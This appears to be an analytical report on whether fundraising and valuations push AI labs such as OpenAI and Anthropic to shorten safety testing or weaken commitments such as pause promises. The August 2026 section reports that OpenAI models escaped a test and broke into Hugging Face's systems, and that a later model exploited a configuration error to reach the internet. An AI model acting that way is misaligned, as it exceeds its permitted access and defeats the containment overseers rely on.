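In a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him. Indonesia's investigators of the first crash also found mistakes in maintenance and in the crew's response, so commercial pressure was only part of the cause.

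The contract and the meeting notes date from the time of the decisions and connect money to a particular safety step. They don't show that the pressure came from Boeing's shareholders, since a privately owned Boeing would also have lost orders to Airbus. The case shows that a rich company can cut safety corners when a rival has a better product, even though it has far more to lose from a disaster than it saves by cutting them.

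After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, US investigators partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve, as Cohn and Wardlaw recount.

### How well the comparison fits AI

An AI lab that can't close its next funding round is more like Rose's struggling airlines than a lab that is losing money as planned. Independent labs often plan to lose billions and raise the money in advance, so a loss doesn't necessarily put them in the position of an airline with thin profits.

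The metal mines may be the better guide to a boom in AI. Investors are most willing to fund a lab when demand for its models is growing quickly, which is also when the lab would lose the most sales from a delay. If labs behave like the mines, a large funding round in a boom won't necessarily slow them down, because the money arrives when they have more reason to hurry. This is only an analogy, but it is a reason to doubt that labs will be careful just because they can afford to be.

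The other industries also had stronger outside checks. Airlines and factories have regulators and insurers, and earnings pressure had the least effect where injuries soon brought consequences for the firm. AI labs still make many of their own decisions about testing, so financial pressure might affect them more than it affected factories, though no study of factories can prove that.

Managers in older industries mostly knew what could go wrong. For example, a worn cable may snap, and someone can estimate the chance of that and the cost of replacing the cable. Much of AI safety work is finding out what a new model can do. If a lab cuts this work, the lab and anyone who studies it later may never learn what danger it accepted.

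Injury statistics may also be a poor guide to disasters. Before the Texas City explosion, BP had wrongly taken its improving injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe, according to an independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker. The leading causes of workplace injuries are falls, overexertion and contact with objects, so a link between debt and injuries doesn't establish that debt is also linked to catastrophes. The findings about cash might also not apply to an accident that even the richest lab couldn't afford.

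Small samples are a further problem. Rose's airlines had roughly 980 accidents in 30 years, about 120 of them fatal, and the effect of profit was still hard to separate from chance. Frontier AI has around ten major developers and few recorded accidents. If labs that were short of cash caused 10% more harm, nobody could detect it from accident records. A lack of visible differences between funding models is therefore not evidence that funding is harmless.

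Researchers studying airline safety had few accidents to analyze, so they also counted incidents, which were almost 30 times as common. For AI labs, the nearest equivalents are cut corners such as shortened tests and late system cards. These are easier to observe than accidents, but counts of them depend on how much each lab discloses, just as Rose's incident counts depended on what airlines reported.

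## Do fundraising and valuations push independent labs to release early?

An independent lab signs contracts for computing power long before it knows what it will earn. When sales don't cover the bills, the lab has to raise money. Its valuation, the price investors put on the whole company, depends largely on how fast the lab is growing and whether its models are among the best. Releasing a model late can hurt both, so a lab that needs money for computing could end up shortening a safety test.

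OpenAI is the clearest example of a lab in this position. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, including roughly $300 billion to Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft. That averages about $175 billion a year. In August 2026 OpenAI's revenue was still only about $40 billion a year, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). Some of the deals were only letters of intent, though, and in February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion in total computing spending by 2030, according to CNBC reporting summarised in 凤凰网's *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元* (2026).

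A lower valuation hurts existing owners more when the company is selling a larger share of itself. In autumn 2026 OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, not counting the new money, and then cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion. At the lower valuation, investors would get 2.3% of the company for their $30 billion instead of 2.1%. In March 2025 OpenAI was selling about 13% of itself, and the same percentage cut in valuation would have reduced the owners' share by a further 1.4 percentage points. If valuations create pressure to release early, that pressure should have been stronger in 2025. In either year, failing to raise the money would have been far worse for the owners than a lower valuation.

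### What investors asked for

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Reuters reported that investors could ask for their money back, or renegotiate the price, if within two years OpenAI did not restructure as a for-profit company and remove the cap on their returns. Thrive Capital, which led the round, also got an option to invest up to $1 billion more at the same price if OpenAI met a revenue goal.

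OpenAI's next funding round had a closer deadline for restructuring. In March 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, at a valuation of $300 billion. OpenAI would receive $10 billion first and the rest by the end of 2025, but the total would fall to $20 billion if it had not restructured by then. It finished restructuring on 28 October.

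Half of what was then the largest private funding round in history depended on a change to OpenAI's legal form. OpenAI had capped investors' returns in 2019 so that profits above the cap would go to the nonprofit, and the restructuring removed that cap. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped a proposal to end the nonprofit's control, so investors got less than it had first planned.

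These terms are good evidence that funding can change a lab's promises, because they set a condition, a date and a penalty. They are much weaker evidence about testing, because none of the reported terms required OpenAI to launch a model by a particular date, and Thrive's revenue goal rewarded growth without specifying how to achieve it.

### Employee share sales

Employees of an unlisted company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. OpenAI has repeatedly arranged such sales, at valuations of $86 billion in early 2024, $157 billion later that year and $500 billion in October 2025. In the October 2025 sale, current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares. The money went to them and did not fund computing power, so any pressure these sales create to release early must come through the lab's employees.

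Employees' financial stake in their lab's valuation could create strong pressure to release early. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it put in doubt a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at $86 billion. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. They may have acted out of loyalty, or because they thought the board had behaved badly, but many also stood to lose a large payment. An employee who asks to delay a model may similarly risk lowering the value of their own and their colleagues' shares.

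Shares can also discourage people from speaking after they leave. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's exit documents let it cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to promise not to criticise it. Altman apologised, said OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's shares, and withdrew the terms. But employees who have already sold some of their shares can more easily afford to object or resign, so a share sale's effect on safety could change once the sale is over. There is no public evidence that a share sale has ever moved a release date.

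### The GPT-4o tests and Jan Leike's resignation

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, on 13 May 2024. It was one of the first models tested under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. In July the Washington Post reported that safety staff had felt pressured to rush the tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had already set, and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that the work had been squeezed into a week, but that this was enough time to complete it.

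An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. OpenAI published the system card in August, almost three months after the launch, and rated the model's ability to persuade people as a medium risk, which the framework allowed.

The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI executives had wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference, which began on 14 May. The conference explains the launch date much better than fundraising does, since the nearest share sale had been about three months earlier and OpenAI's next funding round didn't close until October. OpenAI still expected to need more money that year, so its leaders may have cared about investors too.

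Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in the same week. On 17 May Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Fortune reported that the team never received close to that amount and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests. Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had much more to do. A day later, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the company's safety record.

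If Fortune's account is right, OpenAI withheld resources it had set aside for safety, which is a more concrete failing than a poor safety culture. But the timing of Leike's resignation is weak evidence of its cause. He described a disagreement with OpenAI's leaders that had lasted "for quite some time", so neither Google's conference nor a funding round explains it well. Computing power was scarce, and product teams couldn't use the chips that OpenAI gave to long-term safety research. A lab might favor its product teams to impress investors, serve customers or keep up with Google.

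### Testing in days and the code red

The Financial Times reported on 11 April 2025, after speaking to eight people familiar with the testing, that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Some testers had less than a week to examine o3, a model OpenAI was about to release, whereas GPT-4's testers had about six months to test it before its launch in 2023. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months.

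OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation could explain part of the reduction, since computers can quickly run many tests that people once did by hand, but it is a less convincing explanation for tests that depend on experts exploring an unfamiliar model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time.

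OpenAI announced the $40 billion SoftBank deal 11 days before the Financial Times report. If a shortage of money had been the main reason for the short tests, the deal should have relieved some of the pressure, although three-quarters of the money was yet to come. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, and Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, which fits these dates better than fundraising does. But testing had been getting shorter over two years, so the events of one spring can explain only a small part of the change.

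On 1 December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. OpenAI would delay work on advertising and on shopping and health assistants so that more people could improve ChatGPT. Thirteen days earlier, Google had released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on many tests. The Verge reported that OpenAI brought forward the launch of its next model, GPT-5.2, in response. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives refused some employees' requests for more time to improve the model. OpenAI released it on 11 December.

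Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, replied that the code red had brought more resources to ChatGPT but had not prompted that week's release of GPT-5.2, which had been in development for months. The code red shows strong release pressure, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI dropped any safety tests.

This release came close to fundraising too, but Gemini 3 is the better explanation for it. SoftBank's last payment, of $22.5 billion, was due that month, and news of talks about another large round came out soon afterwards. However, OpenAI had already met the condition for SoftBank's payment, and the code red postponed advertising, a new source of income.

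| Episode | Nearest funding event | Nearest rival launch | Which fits better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o tests, May 2024 | Employee share sale about three months earlier | Google's conference, the day after the launch | Rival |
| Leike's resignation, May 2024 | The same share sale | The same conference | Neither, because the dispute was older |
| Report of shorter tests, April 2025 | SoftBank deal, 11 days earlier | Llama 4, 6 days earlier | Rival, but only weakly |
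| Code red, December 2025 | SoftBank's last payment, the same month | Gemini 3, 13 days earlier | Rival |

Even where a rival's launch better explains the timing of a release, fundraising may still have mattered. In November 2025, after Google had caught up, Altman warned staff of "temporary economic headwinds", according to The Information. OpenAI could lose customers to a better Google model and then find its next shares harder to sell. The dates alone can't show whether a lab released a model to compete with a rival or to help it raise money.

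### Anthropic's finances in 2026

By mid-2026, Anthropic had used only a small part of the money it had raised from investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis of the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), reports that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion. The usual argument about fundraising assumes that an independent lab is always about to run short of money, which was no longer true of Anthropic.

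Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Its ordinary operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, and it spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-term assets. Its accounts showed a loss of $80 billion for the half-year, but Tully explains that most of this came from a rise in the value of notes that investors could convert into shares, which took no cash out of the company.

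The computing commitments are much larger than the cash, though analysts count them differently:

- Tully adds up seven agreements worth $630 billion, of which 70%, or $441 billion, can't be cancelled.
- Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, count at least $475 billion for cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion with leases on chips.
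- Mowshowitz gives a total of roughly $800 billion.

Anthropic couldn't cover even the smallest of these figures with the money it already had. Its customers have made much weaker commitments to it. Many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and at the end of June Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, as Herrera and Kahn report. Anthropic acknowledges the consequence in its S-1: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

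If the $441 billion in computing commitments that Anthropic can't cancel fell due evenly over seven years, it would owe $63 billion a year. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at an annual rate, which would cover those payments but leave little for anything else. Anthropic also has $122 billion in savings, enough to cover almost two years of the payments without any sales. The real payments may be uneven, and Anthropic will probably sign more contracts. Still, a lab in this position has enough money to hold a model back for a month, though it would struggle if customers thought its models were second-rate for a year or two.

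The third quarter was a mild example of that second problem. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that revenue had risen from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, when Anthropic made its first operating profit. Growth then slowed to 45%. Mowshowitz thinks this was partly because customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by a new one from OpenAI, though seasonal changes in demand may also have contributed. Williams instead raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products was starting to run out.

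Anthropic therefore had little need for another private funding round, but it did need growth. The pressure to release came more from customers who could leave and suppliers who would still expect payment. Anthropic created some of that pressure itself, because every contract it can't cancel leaves its leaders less room to refuse a release later, however much cash they have when they sign.

Much of the spending was also a choice to keep up with rivals. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models, and $2.4 billion on serving its customers. If it had only wanted to cover its costs, it could have cut development spending and made a large profit. It kept spending because it expected to lose business if its next models were worse than its rivals'.

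According to Tully, Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 and was preparing an IPO from which it stood to raise about $100 billion more. But it no longer needed to raise money to get through the year. The same can't be assumed of a smaller lab such as Z.ai.

### OpenAI slows down in August 2026

OpenAI decided to slow down even though it was in a weaker position than Anthropic. It expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about $10 billion more than a year's revenue at its August rate, according to ThePrint. It was also behind Anthropic in sales and had filed confidentially for an IPO in June. Its decision suggests that fundraising pressure does not always keep a lab from slowing down.

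In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were apparently looking for material to help them complete the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the break-in caught OpenAI officials off guard.

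OpenAI then found that Astra, a different model it had not yet released, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out its highest level of cyber risk. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready.

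OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Much of the slowdown affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | From just after the break-in; a limited way to run code returned fairly quickly, and other work resumed case by case |
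| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | From 7 August; much of it was still paused on 18 August |

OpenAI did not stop all frontier research, and it continued to sell its existing models. But it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring would use extra computing power equal to about 20% of the amount being monitored. These details come from OpenAI, and the news reports mostly repeat them.

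In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Training had resumed by 24 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI's recent fundraising may partly explain the delay. The company raised $122 billion in March, at a valuation of $852 billion, so it could pay for a delay even though it was spending more than it earned. Continuing would also have been risky for the business, because a second break-in could have brought lawsuits, new regulation and a lower IPO price. Altman told TIME that "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum", but after a public security failure, slowing down may have served both safety and OpenAI's finances.

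This makes August 2026 a different test from May 2024. Before the GPT-4o launch, staff were looking for dangers that might not exist. In 2026, OpenAI's models had already attacked another company, and the attack was widely known. In the terms of the earlier worked example, managers now had good reason to think more time would prevent a large loss. The slowdown is evidence that an independent lab can stop when the danger is obvious, but it is weaker evidence of what such a lab does when a danger is only possible.

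Investors don't seem to have punished OpenAI. They approached it with offers in September (凤凰网), and *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks* (Hilotin) described the talks in mid-September, four weeks after the August announcement. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reported that people involved called the round an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO. That suggests OpenAI was taking advantage of investors' interest and wasn't desperate for cash. It had meanwhile put off the IPO.

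OpenAI cut the valuation for its new funding round from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion after a sharp fall in AI companies' shares, according to 杨's *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. It received the first $11 billion in early November, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). The lower valuation was still almost 50% above the one in March. However, investors may have been paying for Astra's abilities, which OpenAI had advertised by announcing that the model might be too dangerous to release. They might be less patient with a lab that paused without an impressive new model to show them.

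The autumn pause also ended at a convenient time for OpenAI's fundraising. On 22 October OpenAI told investors that it wanted their signatures by the end of the following week, and news that training had resumed came within two days. The security work may have been finished by then, and no public evidence shows that the funding round hurried it.

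## Can a mission-led independent lab afford to put safety first?

An independent lab can choose its investors and write its own rules, so it may be able to limit the pressure that comes with their money. Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI because they worried about the dangers of AI, built their company on that hope. Their argument has five steps: founders give the lab a public purpose, investors accept that purpose before investing, the company's legal form protects it, customers and staff reward it, and rivals copy the resulting safety measures. If every step holds, an independent lab could be more careful than an AI unit inside a company that exists to sell advertising.

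### The five steps and their weak points

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that its main duty was to humanity. It promised to stop competing with another safety-minded project and start helping it if that project came close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why people who fear such systems might build them. The worst dangers may appear only in very capable models, and some safety methods work only on large models, so safety researchers need a lab that trains such models.

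This purpose also gives the lab a reason to hurry. To stay near the frontier, it needs about as much computing power, and therefore money, as rivals that don't share its worries about safety. Anthropic called this a difficult trade-off and didn't claim to have resolved it. Matuschak, in *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, objected that Anthropic's essay never discusses what founders, funders and employees stand to gain, although all of them would face "enormous net incentives to accelerate".

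Anthropic told its investors early that it would be run in an unusual way, writing a first version of its oversight trust into the documents for its 2021 funding round. But its early investors were unusually concerned about AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds AI safety research, led that round, and Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, led the next. Few people with that concern can pay for a frontier model. A common objection is that large investors won't fund a lab that might withhold its product, because a model nobody can buy earns them nothing.

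Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 while its published policy still contained a promise to pause, so the objection is wrong if taken literally. But investors may have accepted that promise because they never expected Anthropic to pause. According to TechCrunch, Anthropic told investors in a 2023 pitch that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch, which is a reason to invest in a lab that keeps going.

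Anthropic expects customers to reward its purpose because sales pay for the large models that its safety research needs. But customers may like buying from a careful company and still dislike particular safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) reports that the filters that stop Claude from helping people make biological weapons sometimes block harmless requests, and that customers then complain or ask for exemptions. Holden Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.

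Staff may be a better source of support for safety. Karnofsky thinks safety policies work mainly because some employees believe in them. Those employees can object to a bad decision or leave, although many also own shares that could lose value during a long pause.

The evidence that rivals copy safety measures is fairly good. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023 and that 11 other companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026. California, New York and the European Union then drew on these frameworks when they wrote their rules. Governments were partly responsible for the spread, though. Britain asked leading labs for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the next summit 16 companies promised to publish them. Rivals can also copy a decision to weaken safety commitments, and OpenAI,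 Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened some of their own.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Public benefit corporation law lets directors weigh safety against profit, but it doesn't make them answer to the public. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the body Anthropic set up in 2023 to try to fill that gap. The trust's five trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the directors, and they receive advance notice of certain major decisions.

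Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was designed to gain power over the company's board. It could at first choose one of five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising targets, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Raising more outside money could therefore let the Trust choose more directors. By April 2026 it had chosen a majority of the board.

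The trustees can't order Anthropic to delay a model, only choose directors who might. Anthropic expects the trustees to stay out of ordinary commercial decisions. Its one example of their role is making sure that the company's leaders test new models for catastrophic risks and don't put being first to market above everything else.

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. When Anthropic created the Trust, it also gave a board seat to investors in that funding round and later ones.

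The most serious objection is that a large enough majority of the other shareholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic has never shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders dislike. Anthropic's defence is that the Trust is an experiment that may need repair, and that the required majority rises as the Trust gains power.

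There is no public evidence that the Trust has ever delayed a model. It may have influenced decisions privately, and directors who know that the trustees can remove them may behave differently. But it didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment in February 2026. The board, which had to consult the trustees about that change, approved it unanimously. Two months later, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. That should help the trustees learn about dangers, though they still couldn't stop a release themselves.

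### What caution has cost

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research and didn't release it. OpenAI then launched ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months. Anthropic began offering Claude to customers in early 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

By waiting to release Claude, Anthropic may have lost its best chance to lead the consumer market, but nobody can say how much it lost, because an earlier release might not have become popular. Anthropic was also a small company that would have struggled to serve millions of people. Even OpenAI hadn't expected ChatGPT's success, so Anthropic may not have known how much it was giving up. It had also raised $580 million that April, so it could afford to wait.

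In February 2025, days before Anthropic planned to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a trial suggested that the model might help people make biological weapons. TIME later described staff working urgently to decide whether it was safe. Anthropic concluded that the model didn't need stricter safeguards and released it on 24 February, so any delay was short and probably cost the company little. The episode shows that a worrying result could interrupt a launch, but not what Anthropic would have done if the answer had required months of work.

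In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards for its next large model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. It later described the cost to the company as reasonable. But eight days before the launch, it had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders who might steal the model. Anthropic said such thefts hardly affected the dangers in question. Karnofsky adds that full protection against the company's own technical staff would have been unrealistic in the time available.

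Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 put more money at risk. The US military wanted Claude to be available for "any lawful use", while Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump announced that the government would cancel Anthropic's contract. On 5 March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which barred its products from defence contracts, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* recounts.

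The contract was worth up to $200 million, which is small compared with Anthropic's revenue. The larger threat was Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's statement that no company doing business with the military could deal with Anthropic. Such a ban could have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, which supply its computing power, although the Center for AI Safety notes that Hegseth had no authority to impose it. Anthropic's executives told a court that the dispute could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. A federal judge temporarily blocked the government's measures in late March, but in April an appeals court refused to suspend a related designation.

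Anthropic may also have gained from refusing. In early March more than a million people a day were signing up for Claude, and revenue more than doubled in the next quarter. Giving in might have upset employees and customers who had chosen the company for its principles. Still, the company couldn't have counted on those gains when it refused, so the refusal is the best evidence that its leaders will risk serious money for a principle. But that principle concerned how a customer could use Claude, and a lab might hold firm on that while shortening its safety tests.

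In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important programs, so they could fix the flaws first, and offered them free use worth up to $100 million. It also gave up whatever it would have earned from a general release.

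Anthropic may also have had reasons besides safety for limiting access to the model. It was expensive to run, and the company may not have had enough computing power to offer it widely. The announcement also advertised the model's capabilities, and limited access made it harder for competitors to copy. Anthropic could absorb the lost sales because its revenue was growing so quickly. As with OpenAI's slowdown that August, the danger was concrete, and an attack made with the model could have badly damaged the company. Holding it back was probably in Anthropic's own interest, even if its leaders would have done so anyway.

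### Dropping the pause commitment

None of these decisions required Anthropic to stop building more capable models, though for more than two years its safety framework could have. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) set out safety levels, with stronger protections for more dangerous models. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models needed stronger protections than it had in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

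Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and made the promise depend on competitors.

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must delay | When its models get ahead of the required protections | When it has a clear lead but can't make a strong case for safety, or when all its close competitors have strong protections and it doesn't |
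| Which models count | Any that reach the next danger level | Only those that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top research teams |
| When the delay ends | When the protections are ready | When Anthropic has made its case, lost its lead or matched its competitors, depending on the situation |
| Exceptions | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe | Most situations in which careless competitors are close behind |
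| Preparing financially | A promise to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" | No such promise among the governance rules |

The financial promise matters most to whether a lab can afford caution, but by the time Anthropic filed its S-1, it had committed to huge computing bills that it couldn't cancel. A company preparing for a long pause would probably have kept more freedom to cut its spending.

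The change was less abrupt than it appears in the table. Since October 2024, a footnote in the policy had included a broader exception that let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor reached the same danger level without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strong protections and could weaken them if competitors didn't follow, whereas under version 3.0 it starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

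Anthropic didn't lower any protections already in use. It also promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. The appendix on competitors was still in the July 2026 version.

### Anthropic's reasons and Karnofsky's defence

Anthropic argued that if it stopped while other developers carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Anthropic (2026) added that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the US government had become less interested in regulation. One company might also be unable to build some of the protections Anthropic had planned for future models. The announcement doesn't mention investors, but Firstpost quotes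 a company statement that cites "heightened competition".

In defence, Karnofsky writes that companies should seek the most "risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain", since safety rules that cost a lot and achieve little will turn people against safety work. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might become capable enough within two years to need protection from hostile states' spies. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without a pause that could last years. He thought that if Anthropic paused on its own initiative, it would look alarmist and probably help its competitors raise money and recruit staff.

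He also describes how the old promise affected the tests. Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher danger lines, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think the company gave in. But he had no obvious reason to invent the pressure, and his account is direct testimony that serious consequences for a company can put pressure on the people who judge a model's risks. A strict pause commitment can therefore make a lab's tests less trustworthy, particularly if the lab evaluates its own models.

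That is a good argument for changing the policy, but not necessarily in this way. Anthropic could have let outsiders make the judgment and kept the consequence. Karnofsky replies that hardly any suitable reviewers exist yet, and that Anthropic is running trials with some.

### The critics' reply

Many critics were angry that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firm. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of Karnofsky's post recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly called the policy an explicit commitment and had said outsiders should hold the company to it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but gave it credit for admitting this before it had to break one.

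The practical objection to the update is that the old promise made a dangerous release embarrassing. Williams and Freund expect that a report admitting high risk, published alongside the model, would cause much less alarm than a broken promise to pause. Even so, they came to see the update more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. The Center for AI Safety objects that any lab can use the same argument about competitors. If each lab weakens its promises because the others might not stop, all of them end up moving faster.

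Later events have partly weakened Karnofsky's case. He predicted that no frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Six months later OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, as its safety framework required, and kept its investors' interest. But it was responding to a real attack, and the slowdown was much shorter than the years Karnofsky feared.

### Did a higher valuation cause the change?

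According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made the pause commitment and $380 billion when it dropped that commitment. A pause would have put more money at risk in 2026 than in 2023. The Center for AI Safety sees the reversal as part of a wider pattern in which AI companies weaken their promises as the profits at stake grow.

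But many other things changed over the same period. Anthropic's models became far more capable, so a promise that had seemed unlikely to matter for years was close to taking effect. Competitors caught up with one another, and Washington lost interest in safety rules. Any of these could have led to the same decision at a company whose value hadn't changed.

The timing doesn't point clearly to investors either. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion, and it appeared a year later. Anthropic closed a $30 billion funding round earlier in the month of the change, but no public document shows that investors asked for the new wording. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* pointed out that news of Hegseth's pressure on Anthropic broke on the same day as the change, but that pressure can't explain a rewrite that had been under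 way for a year.

Even so, Anthropic made a required step conditional, partly to avoid delay. That counts as cutting a safety corner, even if the new policy turns out to be wiser. The evidence supports Anthropic's stated motive, keeping up with competitors, better than it supports a demand from investors. But that motive is partly financial, since Anthropic would also lose sales and investment if it fell behind.

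### A lab without a product

Safe Superintelligence is the clearest test of whether investors will support a lab that withholds its work. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said they would sell nothing until they had built a safe AI far more capable than people. This was meant to keep their work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

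Investors gave the company $1 billion within three months, at a valuation of about $5 billion, and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. So large investors will fund a lab that has no product and may not have one for years.

The investors were probably betting on Sutskever, one of the best-known researchers in the field, and few other founders could raise so much on a promise. In that respect the company is close to a founder-funded lab. The investors had also agreed only to wait for a product that might be enormously valuable, which is different from letting a lab shelve a finished model.

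The amount is small for a frontier lab. Anthropic raised ten times as much in one round in February 2026. Sutskever argued in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the gap in research money was narrower than it looked, because other labs use much of their computing power to serve customers. A lab with no customers can avoid that expense, but it also has no sales revenue to pay for larger models.

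The company faced pressure from competitors even without a product. In 2025 Meta tried to buy it and, after Sutskever refused, hired Gross. In the November interview Sutskever also said that the plan to release nothing until development was finished might change, partly because development could take a long time and because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. An early release would put the company under pressure to keep customers and meet a launch date, which its founders had set out to avoid.

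## Does the stock market push large technology companies to launch?

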